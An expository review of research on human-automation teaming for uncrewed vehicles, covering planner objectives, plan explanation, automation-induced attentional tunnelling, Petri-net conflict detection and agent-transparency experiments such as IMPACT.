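Operators who control the objective can be awkward to judge, as an earlier experiment shows. According to Clare's thesis, Forest, Kahn, Thomer and Shapiro (2007) asked six people to plan a mission for several drones with the help of an algorithm. Some versions of the tool had sliders for weighting five factors: target value, risk, the share of available missiles used, distance and mission time. The instructions encouraged people to maximise target value and minimise mission time.

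By those two measures, a version without adjustable weights produced the best plans. Participants explained that they had set their own limits on risk and considered other factors. The version they rated highest gave them the most control over the objective, and they trusted its solutions more.

Whether the operators planned badly depends on whose definition of error one uses. Suppose one plan attacks ten targets in 60 minutes with a 10% risk of losing a drone, while another attacks nine in 65 minutes with a 1% risk. The first is better on both stated goals, value and time. Many commanders would still choose the second, and an experimenter who scored only those two goals would record that choice as a mistake. The sliders had let the operators plan for an implicit goal that the scoring did not measure.

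Six people are too few to establish how often this happens, and they were planning in advance, with up to 15 minutes to do it. OPS-USERS left less room for private goals, because its designers chose the five priorities to match the performance measures, and participants knew those measures would determine their score. A real commander may have goals that the interface does not offer as options.

Thomer (2007), in a thesis on tools of this kind, used an abstraction hierarchy and ecological interface design to help people judge how far to trust the algorithm. The design affected trust and performance, and in some cases the quality of the final plans. Thomer concluded that operators still needed more information about how the algorithm reached its solution.

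Other work suggests that letting operators adjust the planner's objectives has modest benefits. Clare describes a study of Tomahawk missile planning in which people who could choose and rank the planner's criteria performed about as well as those who planned more manually, but needed significantly fewer steps. *Human-automated planner collaboration in complex resource allocation decision support systems* (2010) compared three ways of sharing a military planning task between people and software and found that none was clearly best.

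### Correcting the operator's picture of the planner

Switches are of little use to an operator who has misunderstood why the planner chose a plan. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), who work in AI planning, treat this problem formally in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They object that planners usually explain a plan in terms of the planner's own model of the task, and they call this kind of explanation a soliloquy. It helps an expert who knows that model well, but other people have a different model in mind, and a good explanation should address the differences.

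A model here consists of the starting situation, the goal, and the available actions with their requirements, effects and costs. The planner has one model, and the operator has an approximate idea of it. A plan needs explaining if it is the cheapest in the planner's model but not in the operator's. Model reconciliation means finding changes to the operator's model that close this gap. An explanation is complete if

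$$C(\pi^*, \widehat{M}) = C^*_{\widehat{M}}$$

where $\pi^*$ is the planner's plan, $\widehat{M}$ is the operator's model after the changes, and $C^*_{\widehat{M}}$ is the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. In words, once the operator has heard the explanation, no other plan looks better.

The complaint about idle vehicles can arise when a target needs photographing as soon as possible and the planner sends a drone that is ten minutes away instead of one that is four minutes away. The operator does not know that the nearer drone has to refuel first, which takes nine minutes, or that a headwind would add one minute to its flight.

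| What the operator learns | Near drone | Distant drone | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 min | 10 min | Near |
| The headwind | 5 min | 10 min | Near |
| The refuelling | 13 min | 10 min | Distant |
| Both | 14 min | 10 min | Distant |

The headwind is real but does not explain the choice. Refuelling alone explains it, so it is the shortest complete explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues' algorithm finds such explanations by starting from the operator's model and trying changes to it until the planner's plan is optimal under the changed model.

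A short explanation of a plan can fail once the person learns more about the robot. Chakraborti and colleagues use the example of a warehouse-style robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves, or it may topple over. Its plan is to pick up a block, tuck, move, and put the block down. Somebody who knows neither requirement will think the tuck is unnecessary, and telling them that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to explain it. But if they later learn that the robot also has to be crouching, the plan will seem to lack a step, unless they know that tucking lowers the body too. An explanation that included this effect of tucking would have been longer, but further information about the robot could not have overturned it. The paper calls this property monotonicity.

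The method assumes that the planner has an accurate description of what the operator believes, in the same formal language as its own model, and that the operator is as good as the planner at working out the best plan. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that in practice a planner would have to learn the operator's model. They evaluated how efficiently their algorithms ran on benchmark problems, which does not show how well people understand the results. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey of the field, notes that people value some explanations more than others even when the theory treats them as equivalent.

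A deeper difficulty arises when the planner's model is missing something. An operator might assume that the model includes the hidden friendly position and be puzzled by a route straight over it. Model reconciliation would correct that assumption by showing the operator that the planner's model has no friendly position there. This is very useful if the operator realizes the model is incomplete and adds the position, but it could be dangerous if the operator concludes that no friendly forces are there. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for the operator to correct the planner's model in response, but their algorithm only moves the operator's model towards the planner's.

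Differing goals cause a similar problem. An operator who learns that the planner penalises fuel use will understand why it proposed one pass over an area, but may still want two. The later book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) still uses the same test, under which an explanation succeeds if the plan is optimal in the person's updated model of the planner. A plan can pass this test without being what the operator wants.

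*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) accepts that preferences and optimisation criteria could count as part of the model to be reconciled, but instead has the user ask a question such as "why not send the near drone?", which the software turns into an extra constraint on the planning problem. In the example above, a plan that had to use the near drone would take 14 minutes, and the operator could judge whether that was acceptable. Asking such a question is close to what people did in OPS-USERS when they dragged a task into the blue schedule. The method doesn't require a model of the operator's beliefs, but it depends on the operator thinking of the right question.

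### Asking for the wrong thing

An operator who misunderstands the planner can also give it the wrong objective. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) starts from the idea that people choose an objective because they believe it will lead the software to produce the outcomes they want and avoid the ones they don't. If they misjudge what the software can do or how it will respond, the objective will be wrong even though they know exactly what they want.

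Their definition follows from this. A person considers an objective good enough if, as they understand the task, every plan they expect it to produce would meet their expectations. The objective is misspecified if a plan that is optimal in the planner's own model breaks at least one of those expectations.

In Mechergui and Sreedharan's main example, a machine can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and after that the machine can do nothing more. The supervisor wants the safe state but is mistaken about which switch leads to it. Suppose the left-hand switch is the unsafe one. The supervisor believes it is safe and rewards the machine for pressing it, so the machine ends up in the unsafe state. A reward for pressing the right-hand switch would have worked, but the supervisor would have rejected it as a mistake. They conclude that there may be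 no single objective that is correct in both the person's model and the machine's.

That conclusion depends on a detail of the set-up. In their formalism the machine earns rewards for actions, and it can take none once it has reached an end state, so the supervisor can reward only pressing a switch. If the supervisor could reward the safe state itself, the same objective would work in both models, and the confusion about the switches would do no harm. This suggests that interfaces should let operators state results and leave the means to the planner. Operators could still make mistakes because, as Mechergui and Sreedharan note, people may fail to rule out an outcome they do not want if they wrongly think it is impossible.

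Operators have many chances to make this kind of error when they set priorities in OPS-USERS. At the five-minute mark, they were ordered to search two particular areas. An operator might draw those areas on the map and then select area coverage, which sounds like the right priority for a search, but the vehicles would ignore the drawn areas. Similarly, an operator told to save fuel as a second priority could switch on the fuel priority and lose a target. In both cases the operator is clear about the goals but wrongly predicts how the planner will respond to the settings.

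In Clare's experiment, 97% of participants said they understood the changing orders and how to adapt the system to them. The experiment did not test whether they could predict the plan that a given setting would produce, so it is hard to know how many were right.

Mechergui and Sreedharan's own remedy keeps the person's stated objective but treats it as evidence of the person's expectations. Their algorithm works out which expectations could have led someone to state that objective, then asks questions to narrow them down. They tested it on standard benchmark problems. They show how a mistaken expectation can produce a bad objective, but not how often operators make such mistakes.

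### Planners that infer priorities

More recent systems also try to spare people from setting weights at all. In *Nudging Automated Planners with Learned User Preferences*, Yaman, Eskridge and colleagues start from much the same complaint as Clare's participants, that many planners cannot produce plans that reflect what their users want. They propose learning those preferences from the user.

Ray, Pandey and Ahmed (2026), in *Data Sparse Inference of Operator Spatial Reward Models in Uncertain Environments*, apply a similar idea to drones searching for missing people. The operator marks a few search areas and landmarks. The software combines these with existing maps, including trail networks, to estimate how much each part of the terrain matters to the operator. The planner then assigns higher rewards to searching the places that matter most. Ten public safety experts, with a median of 13.5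 years' experience, tried the system and rated its usability above average. The system matched their priorities at least as well as an established method that infers goals from examples of behaviour, and it needed much less time and input.

Rescuers would probably find it more natural to mark a hut and a stretch of trail than to choose between "area coverage" and "search tasks". Marking also lets them state where to look without predicting how a weight will affect the route. But the software has to infer what the operator wants everywhere else. A ground team may have already searched an unmarked valley, or the operator may not have thought about it yet, and the drone should treat these two cases very differently.

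## The robot that turned back: a missed low-battery alert

Being able to change a planner's priorities does not help an operator who has not noticed that the plan has changed. In *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions* (2012), Dehais, Causse and colleagues studied this problem in Toulouse with a real ground robot that abandoned its task and headed home while the operator was still steering it.

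The 13 participants worked at ISAE, a French aerospace institute, and had operated robots before. Each sat in a closed room and drove the robot, which was outdoors, from a single screen. The screen showed a panoramic video at the top, along with the current stage of the mission, a map, a message panel, a panel for the battery and sensors, and the control mode. In supervised mode, the robot followed waypoints by itself. Participants could take control by moving the joystick and return control to the robot by releasing it.

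The mission lasted about four minutes. The robot drove to a search area and looked for a striped metal target with "OK" written on one side and "KO" on the other. When the robot came close to the target, the operator received a message to take over and read both sides, which meant bringing the camera within 1.5 metres. While the operator was busy with this, the experimenter triggered a low-battery event. The robot's safety procedure then switched it to supervised mode and sent it back to base by the shortest route.

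The operator counted an unread target as a failure, while the safety procedure was meant to prevent the robot from being stranded without power. The safety procedure was right here, because the researchers had told participants to let the robot return immediately if its battery ran low. They had also explained the signs, had everyone practise the situation once, and checked that they understood. Participants therefore knew the rule, but most did not know that it now applied. In the Navy programme, by contrast, the goal itself was hidden.

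### Nine who fought the robot

Nine of the 13 kept taking control back to read the target. They had about 50 seconds to notice the failure, but said afterwards that they had seen none of the alerts and that the robot's behaviour had surprised them. The other four noticed quickly and let the robot turn back.

| During the battery failure | Nine who persisted | Four who let it return |
|---|---|---|
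| Looked at the battery indicator | None | All |
| Viewing time spent on the video | 95.4% | 82.1% |
| Areas of the screen looked at, on average | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| Heart rate above resting level, beats per minute | 16.8 | 3.2 |

Dehais and colleagues interpret the faster heart rate as a sign of stress and mental effort caused by the conflict. But the four had stopped driving, so they had less to do and were free to look around the screen. That probably explains some of the difference in the table.

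The nine had also begun to look at fewer areas when they took over the steering, before the battery event. The demanding task therefore probably started the narrowing, and the conflict may have made it worse. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a group that did the same steering with a robot that never turned back.

The four who let the robot turn back had looked at more of the screen from the start. Dehais and colleagues suggest that such differences could help predict who will miss an alert, but four people are far too few to establish this. The main count is also imprecise, since nine out of 13 is compatible with a true rate from about 39% to 91%. The experiment used only one kind of conflict.

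### Why the alerts failed

When the battery ran low, the screen changed in three places. The battery icon turned orange with a "Low battery" message below it, the mode label flashed "Supervised" twice, and the mission stage changed to "Back to Base". All three changes were silent and outside the video. When the robot rolled away from the target, it must have looked like a steering problem. Operators steered by watching the video, so they had another reason to keep watching it, although it could not show them why the robot had turned back.

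Psychologists call this narrowing attentional tunnelling. It often accompanies perseveration, which means continuing an activity after the reason for it has gone. Tessier and Dehais describe a vicious circle in which an unexpected change of plan leads to a struggle for control, the struggle narrows the operator's attention, and the operator misses the information that would explain the change.

Commitment may have contributed too. People find it harder to drop a goal the longer they have worked towards it, and reading the target was the purpose of the mission.

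Another alarm would need the same attention that the first three failed to get. Dehais and colleagues argue that warnings usually add information without freeing the operator from the current task, and that pilots in flight simulators have missed audible alarms as well as visual ones. This is a good argument against a fourth icon, but a weaker one against a spoken message such as "battery low, returning to base", which might have reached many of the nine. The experiment used only visual alerts, so it cannot show whether a spoken message would have worked better.

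### Taking the video away

The same group tried removing what held the operator's attention. Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011), in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, used the same robot and mission but added what they call a cognitive countermeasure. It began at the moment of the battery failure:

1. The video disappeared for one second.
2. A message explaining the robot's behaviour took its place for three seconds.
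3. The video returned with the message over it for another three seconds, and then the message disappeared.

The robot stood still throughout. The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive the ordinary alerts either alone or with the countermeasure. After excluding one person because of an eye-tracker problem, they had groups of 12 and 11.

With the ordinary alerts, eight of the 12 operators persisted. With the countermeasure, all 11 noticed the battery failure and understood the robot's behaviour, and ten let it return. The eleventh knowingly carried on for 50 seconds, believing that enough power remained. Tessier and Dehais, who appear to be describing the same experiment, report that nine of the 11 gave control back and two carried on. The result holds up with either count. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 1% of the time if ten operators let the robot return,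 and about 4% of the time if nine did.

Heart rates during the failure averaged 1.6 beats per minute above resting with the countermeasure and 11.5 without it. Participants with the countermeasure spent 60% of their viewing time on the video, compared with 91% in the control group. Some of that drop was inevitable, because the video was missing for four seconds and most people then stopped driving.

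However, the control group may be 12 of the 13 participants from the 2012 paper. Those 13 looked at about 59 areas in total during the failure. If one of them looked at three, the other 12 averaged about 4.67, close to the control group's 4.66. The average ages also match if that person was 23. The reported spread in years of education does not fit an overlap, and neither paper mentions one, but it would be unwise to count nine of 13 and eight of 12 as independent results.

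The countermeasure worked better than three small alerts, but the comparison doesn't show which part of it was responsible. It removed the video, put an explanation where the operator was already looking, and stopped the robot. The best evidence that removing the video helped comes from the first second, before the message appeared. In that second, nine of the 11 operators looked away from the empty space: five at the battery indicator, three at the mission stage and one at the map. If a third group had received the message over uninterrupted video and done just as well, there would be little reason to remove the video.

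### Interrupting an operator who is right

Neither experiment included a robot that turned back for a bad reason. This matters because an operator in the field might have good reason to carry on after a "Low battery" warning, even though the participant who knowingly did so had broken a clear instruction. If the trip home took three minutes and the battery would last five, the operator could spend up to two more minutes on the target and still get the robot back. However, the warning did not show how much time was left.

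Whether to interrupt depends on the chance *p* that the operator has missed something important. Let *B* be the benefit of interrupting in that case, and *C* the cost of interrupting someone who already knows. An interruption is worthwhile on average when

$$pB > (1-p)\,C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

Suppose the benefit is 20. For a slow robot that can safely stop, the harm might be 1, so a 5% chance that the operator has missed the alert is enough. For a drone that someone is steering past a power line, the harm from losing the picture might also be 20, so the chance would have to exceed 50%.

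Dehais and colleagues recommend the countermeasure only as a last resort, when safety is at stake and ordinary alerts have failed. Their experiment removed the video just as the ordinary alerts appeared, so it did not test this use. Some participants might have noticed those alerts without the countermeasure.

A system could wait for signs of tunnelling before it interrupted. Tessier and Dehais combine several measures of gaze and heart rate into an estimate of tunnelling, and show the results for two participants. The estimate rose for both while they were steering. It stayed high for the one who never understood the conflict, but fell within about ten seconds of the end of the conflict for the one who did. Both were concentrating hard on a task that required it, so a high estimate alone is a poor reason to interrupt. It would be a better reason if the system also detected that the battery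 was low and that the operator had not looked at the indicator.

Studies of air traffic control have measured more directly how interruptions affect performance. In *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications*, Imbert, Hodgetts and colleagues (2014) asked 30 specialists, mostly engineers, to guide an aircraft on a simulated radar screen while responding to alerts about other aircraft, which appeared in five designs. Participants sometimes missed coloured text, even when it blinked. They missed no alerts when the rest of the screen darkened, when circles closed in on the aircraft concerned, or when a box pulsed around its label. The darkening and the circles made participants worse at their main task, but the box did not.

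Saint-Lot, Imbert and Dehais (2020), in *Red Alert*, tested a gentler countermeasure on 22 experienced controllers. A translucent orange-red flash covered the screen for 0.3 seconds, leaving everything visible. The controllers detected 69% of collision alerts with the flash and 58% without it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the controllers' main task.

Nobody had told the controllers what the flash meant. The half who worked it out detected 92% of the alerts that came with a flash, while the others detected 47%. Some of the others thought the screen or the software was faulty, or the flash was meant to distract them. Saint-Lot and colleagues conclude that controllers need training. That seems sensible, but spotting an alert after each flash may also have helped some controllers work out what the flash meant.

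### Conflicts as deadlocks

Designers would prefer to find such conflicts before anyone has to interrupt an operator. In *What the heck is it doing?*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais look for them with Petri nets, diagrams of a system's possible states and the changes between them. A Petri net consists of places, transitions and tokens. A token in a place marks a current state. When every place leading into a transition holds a token and the right event occurs, the transition "fires", which removes those tokens and puts tokens in the places that follow.

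Their example is a July 2011 test flight of Ressac, a robot helicopter belonging to the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. The plan was to fly to a waypoint called alpha in phase 1, then from alpha to beta in phase 2. Rain began during phase 1, so a safety pilot took manual control to land the helicopter and unintentionally flew it over alpha on the way. Then the rain stopped, and the pilot gave control back.

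| Moment | Software's token | Crew's token |
|---|---|---|
| The flight begins | Phase 1 | Phase 1 |
| The safety pilot takes over | Phase 1 | Phase 1 |
| The helicopter passes over alpha | Phase 2 | Phase 1 |
| The pilot gives control back | Phase 2 | Phase 1 |

The helicopter set off for beta when the crew expected it to go to alpha. The crew began to panic, and nobody on the test team, about a dozen people plus the pilots, worked out what it was doing.

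In the Petri net, the crew's token can move to phase 2 only if a message that the helicopter has reached alpha arrives during automatic flight. The message arrived while the pilot was flying by hand, and the software will not send it again. The crew's transition can therefore never fire, which is a deadlock. A program can search for such dead transitions without being given the meaning of "phase 1". To find conflicts by comparing beliefs, somebody would have to list every possible mismatch in advance.

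Pizziol and colleagues propose that designers either stop the software from making the change alone or have it inform the crew. Informing the crew may not work, because people miss messages, as the Toulouse robot's operators did. In a Petri net of that experiment, the operator's token would stay at "Search Target" while the robot's moved to "Back to Base". The operator and the robot could still keep taking control from each other, presumably until the battery died.

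Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014), in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, tested the method on an autopilot of their own design and found three automatic changes that could cause a deadlock. They taught ten light-aircraft pilots about all three changes and had them practise recovering from each, then tested the pilots on them in a flight simulator.

- **Climbing instead of levelling off:** air traffic control told the pilots to level off below another aircraft, but the autopilot climbed because they were close to their maximum speed. Eight of the nine pilots who faced this flew too high, and said afterwards that they had not noticed.
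- **Disconnecting:** a gust of fast wind pushed the aircraft over its speed limit, and the autopilot switched itself off. All ten pilots noticed, and seven dealt with it correctly.
- **Levelling off instead of descending:** eight of nine pilots noticed, but only one corrected the problem. Most thought the autopilot had failed.

The Petri net had flagged all three in the same way, so the designers could not use it to predict which one pilots would miss. The method also cannot guarantee that it finds every conflict. The experiment did not include automatic changes that the analysis had classified as harmless, so it does not show that the flagged changes were worse than those.

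Petri nets of this kind are best at finding conflicts about what is happening. They would not detect the Navy's problem if the operator knew what the drone was doing but wanted it to fly a second pass.

### NASA's wildfire assistant

Watching batteries gets harder with several vehicles. In October 2024, the University of New Hampshire and the US ocean agency NOAA ran two uncrewed survey vessels at once in the Gulf of Maine, partly to study the mental load on operators and how to manage the vessels' endurance, according to Schmidt and Bergeron's *User Interface and Watchstation Improvements Required for Multi-vehicle USV Operations* (2025).

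A NASA simulation from the same year tested an assistant that watches for such problems. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues asked ten certified drone pilots to supervise four small drones mapping a wildfire. The assistant showed the risk to the mission as a number from 0 to 100, with a graph of the last four minutes, and sent a chat message whenever the number changed. The pilot could type "why" to get the reasons. Once the risk reached 50, the assistant recommended a "play", a stored set of actions such as returning to base, and selected the drones it applied to, but the pilot decided whether to use it.

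Each pilot faced two problems in separate trials, once with the assistant and once without it. In one, a drone's battery drained unusually fast. In the other, worsening weather reduced visibility for all four drones.

| Pilots who acted | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Battery problem | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Weather problem | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Pilots who acted on the weather took 67 seconds on average without the assistant and 34 with it. Dulchinos and colleagues report no significant difference in objective performance, but the battery result is hard to dismiss. Eight pilots acted on the low battery only when they had the assistant, and none did so only without it. If the assistant made no difference, a result this one-sided would occur less than 1% of the time.

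The pilots rated their own situation awareness almost the same with the assistant (27.3 out of 46) as without it (27.4), even though most of them had missed the failing battery when they were on their own. People cannot lower their rating for something they never noticed, so questionnaires like this are a poor way to find out whether a display hides important events.

The study can be reconciled with the argument from Toulouse that more alerts may not help. The NASA pilots rated their workload as low and were not steering anything by hand, so they probably had attention to spare for a message. The study also compared sending a message with leaving pilots to find the problem on their own, rather than with giving them a conventional alarm.

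The researchers had scripted the assistant's advice, so it was always sound. Nine of the ten pilots followed its recommendations in both trials, and the tenth acted before receiving one. Half of the pilots carried out the first play without previewing it, which saved time here but could encourage automation bias. Several pilots wanted the assistant to explain its reasons without being asked.

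## IMPACT: showing the reasons behind a recommended plan

NASA's wildfire assistant gave sound advice in every trial, so the pilots had no mistakes to catch. In one experiment with IMPACT, a US military control station for unmanned vehicles, more than a third of the recommended plans were wrong. The researchers varied how much of the reasoning behind each plan operators could see.

IMPACT stands for Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies. In *Humans and Autonomy*, Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) describe it as a joint project of three US armed services. One operator supervises aircraft, ground robots and boats that respond to suspicious activity around a coastal base, such as someone approaching the shoreline.

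### Calling a play

An IMPACT operator starts by calling a "play", a stored plan like the ones NASA's assistant recommended. Frost, Ruff and Behymer (2022), in *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface*, give the example of watching a building from the air. Once the operator has called that play, three programs share the work:

1. An intelligent agent recommends a vehicle, using estimated travel time, fuel use and other criteria.
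2. A route-planning algorithm finds the best way to the building, taking account of constraints such as no-fly zones.
3. A monitoring program follows the play and alerts the operator if, for example, the vehicle will arrive late.

The operator has the final say and can adjust the plan or pick a different option. *Enabling human-autonomy teaming with multi-unmanned vehicle control interfaces* (Calhoun, Bartik and colleagues, 2021) adds that the operator can choose anything from manual control to full autonomy for each vehicle or task.

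A play lets an operator state an explicit goal quickly, but it may not provide a way to enter an implicit one, such as keeping the drone out of sight.

Frost and her colleagues also tested a list of current tasks that IMPACT operators share with their teammates. The 24 participants rated it well but wanted to see the important details without opening a separate window for each task. Kilgore and Voshell had the same objection to pop-up windows. In response to the participants, the designers added a bar under each task's icon that fills up as the operator finishes its parts, and gave each task the same colour as the plays that serve it, but they had not yet tested the new version.

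### Comparing rival plans on one chart

According to Barnes and colleagues, operators cannot follow the agent's processing in IMPACT, but they can compare the resulting options on a chart that shows trade-offs in factors such as fuel consumption and time to target. Hansen, Calhoun and colleagues presented a display for comparing alternative courses of action in 2016.

One common chart of this kind has a vertical axis for each criterion, with the best value at the top. Each plan is a line that crosses all the axes. For example, suppose an unidentified boat is approaching the shore and the operator wants a clear picture of it.

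| Plan | Arrives in | Fuel used | Chance of a clear picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near drone (recommended) | 4 min | 30% | 70% |
| Robot boat | 9 min | 10% | 90% |
| Distant drone | 7 min | 40% | 60% |

The distant drone's line runs below the near drone's on every axis. The distant drone is slower, burns more fuel and takes worse pictures, so no sensible weighting of these criteria could favour it, and the operator can rule it out immediately. The lines for the near drone and the robot boat cross because the drone arrives five minutes sooner, but the boat uses less fuel and takes better pictures. The choice between them depends on whether arriving five minutes sooner matters more than saving fuel and getting better pictures.

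The chart can mislead an operator about how much the drone's lead matters. The distance between two lines is easy to mistake for importance, but it depends on how the designer scaled the time axis. The same lead fills the whole height of the screen if the axis runs from four minutes to nine, and almost disappears if it runs from zero to sixty.

A chart like this would have helped the airline pilot in the Flight Planning Testbed who rejected a western route because of one bad feature, since it shows all the features of both routes side by side. It would have shown him that the gap between two storms might close only if someone had included that risk as an axis.

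### What the agent proposes, why, and what it expects

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model in 2014 as a guide to what else the screen should show. They adapted the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the things around them, then understands what they mean, then predicts what will happen next. They applied the same three steps to understanding a software agent. The right-hand column continues the invented case.

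| Level | What the operator should learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's goal, current state and proposed action | Send the near drone to photograph the boat |
| 2 | Its reasons, including constraints and trade-offs | The near drone can get there first, and the boat may land soon |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how sure it is | Arrival in 4 minutes, but the wind forecast is two hours old |

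The model's developers thought a hurried operator might need only two of the three, the proposal and the expected result, according to *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. Nobody had tested this when Bhaskara wrote.

Level 3 combines predictions with reasons to doubt them, and the two can have different effects. The prediction "Arrival in 4 minutes" makes the plan look better, while the age of the forecast is a reason to doubt that prediction. The experiments' results differ most on whether telling operators about such doubts helps.

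### When the recommended plan was wrong

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model on a simplified simulation of IMPACT. For each mission, the agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as an alternative. Participants also received four messages, such as patrol reports and vehicle updates, and two of them were relevant to the choice. The messages supported Plan A in 63% of the missions and Plan B in the rest.

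Every participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The most basic showed only the plan, such as having a certain aircraft search around a friendly boat. The next added the reasons for the plan, in a text box and a wheel whose wedges represented factors such as speed and sensor coverage. The most detailed display also showed uncertainty, by making wedges and vehicle icons transparent and by adding notes, for example that fog might affect a vehicle's speed.

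Bhaskara gives the correct acceptance and correct rejection rates for the two fuller displays, and their improvement over the basic display. The other figures in this table are calculated from these.

| Display | Accepted Plan A when it was right | Rejected Plan A when it was wrong | Accepted Plan A when it was wrong | Right choices overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 45% | 68% |
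| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 33% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 19% | 86% |

Someone who accepted every Plan A without reading it would have been right 63% of the time. With the plan alone, participants did only about five percentage points better, so their review added little. With the fullest display, their review added 23 points.

With the explanations, participants accepted more of the good plans and fewer of the bad ones, which suggests that the explanations helped them judge the plans. If the explanations had only made the advice more persuasive, participants would have accepted more of the bad plans as well. General suspicion caused by the notes on uncertainty would have led them to reject more of the good plans.

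Mercado and colleagues found no significant difference between the displays in response time or workload, so these gains seem to have had little downside. Participants also trusted the agent's suggestions more with the fullest display than with the most basic one, even though they rejected more of the agent's mistakes.

However, the set-up probably made the displays look more effective than they were. Participants chose between two plans, so anyone who found a fault in Plan A could get the right answer by choosing Plan B. The pilots in the airline experiment had to work out a better route themselves, and some who considered alternatives still picked the bad route. The agent was also wrong so often that participants had good reason to keep checking.

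The agent's explanations were always accurate, even when its recommendation was wrong. A real planner with a faulty sensor would give a faulty explanation, perhaps a convincing one. It also cannot warn an operator about missing information when it has not detected the gap. An operator who has seen fog mentioned on the display knows which part of the reasoning a later message about fog affects. But if the message reports a broken camera that the planner lists as working, the display may not show that the plan depends on that camera.

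Operators sometimes know things that the automation does not. In *Avoiding automation surprise* (Grindley, Phillips and colleagues, 2025), nine pilots of medium and large drones each described a time when they had intervened in automated flight. Three had dealt with a developing fault that the system had not yet reported, and three had avoided bad weather. The researchers chose pilots who could recall such an event, so the interviews do not measure how common such events are. When explaining what they did, the pilots most often mentioned the information on their displays.

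### Separating predictions from doubts

The fullest display in Mercado's experiment combined predictions and uncertainty, so the experiment could not show whether each helped. The same research group then separated them. In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) studied how a simulated agent's transparency affected performance, response time, workload and trust in a base-defence task. A 2016 report, apparently of the same work, compared three displays. All three gave the plan and the reasons for it. One added predictions, and another added both predictions and uncertainty.

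In the uncertainty condition, the agent reported what information was missing and what the plan assumed in its place. In a search for a man, for example, the length of the search was unknown, and the plan assumed that the vehicles would find him quickly. This is more useful than a warning alone, because an operator who has just heard that the man is hiding can see that the assumption is wrong.

Participants did best with the uncertainty information. Barnes and colleagues write that participants improved most clearly at rejecting wrong recommendations, with a similar trend in accepting right ones. Bhaskara is more cautious because the 2016 report gave no statistics showing whether the differences between displays were significant.

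*Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of an unmanned-vehicle interface built on the SAT model, found that performance rose when the display showed uncertainty, but usability appeared to fall. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017) likewise warn in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* that showing uncertainty may reduce usability and trust. In Mercado's experiment, however, trust was highest with the display that included uncertainty.

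Designers who rely on user ratings could therefore remove information that helps operators catch mistakes. It would be safer to measure how often people accept bad plans and treat the ratings as a separate result. An unpopular display may still need work, since operators in the field can ignore it or switch it off.

### When one more fact made things worse

Another Army experiment found that a single extra fact could undo the benefit of an explanation. Wright and colleagues had participants guide a convoy of manned and unmanned vehicles through a simulated town while they watched for threats and answered radio messages. An agent sometimes recommended a change of route. Bhaskara describes the three versions:

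- The agent recommended a change and gave no reason.
- It also gave the reason, for example dense fog in the area.
- It gave the reason and when it had received the report, for example an hour ago.

People who saw the reason without the time accepted significantly fewer wrong recommendations than either of the other groups. Those who also saw the time did not do significantly better than people who saw no reason. The three groups did not differ in how often they rejected good advice or in response time.

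So the extra detail made participants more likely to accept bad advice than they were with the explanation alone, though no more likely than they were at the start. Barnes and colleagues blame superfluous information, but the age of a report matters because fog can lift in an hour. A better explanation may be that participants realized the fog might have gone but had no good way to check and plenty of other work to do, so they took the easier option of deferring to the agent.

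User ratings were again misleading. Participants rated the version with only the reason less usable than the other two, although it led to the fewest wrong acceptances. In a second convoy experiment, where participants had more information about their surroundings, the agent's reasons made little difference to complacency. An explanation may help most when operators have few other ways to check a recommendation.

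Bhaskara's review covers five studies, and the results of the others are also mixed. In one, participants chose routes for a team of soldiers and a robot. They used less fuel when the display explained the routes, but adding predictions raised fuel use again, and the explanations had no clear effect on battery use. Participants also spent longer at each checkpoint when they had more to read. In a study of a robot that accompanies an infantry squad, predictions improved participants' understanding of the robot's reasoning and plans, but adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit.

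None of the studies that measured workload found a significant effect of transparency. That is encouraging, but the simulations were short, and Bhaskara notes that nobody had tested whether time pressure or extra tasks would change the results. The studies also did not measure whether participants came to understand the agent better, which is supposed to be why transparency helps.

The benefit of transparency may also depend on the kind of automation. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments on plant control. Transparency helped people when the automation controlled individual components. It did not help in the third experiment, where the automation took over whole procedures and had its own separate displays. IMPACT is closer to that third case, because calling one play sets off a chain of decisions about vehicles, routes and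 timing. But the change in displays could also explain the result, so it is only a reason for caution.

### Pictures of different ages

*Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Andersson and Othman, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, shows more directly how old information affects an operator. In its experiment, 33 people supervised a simulated ground vehicle carrying supplies. A drone flew about ten seconds ahead of the vehicle, and the drone's view appeared in a corner of the screen.

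At a narrow passage, the vehicle stopped and prompted the operator to let it continue or take over. The vehicle's live camera showed a clear path. In half of the trials the researchers analysed, the drone's earlier picture also showed a clear path, and in the other half it showed a truck or fallen logs in the way. When the two pictures conflicted, the operator had to decide which to believe before deciding whether to trust the vehicle.

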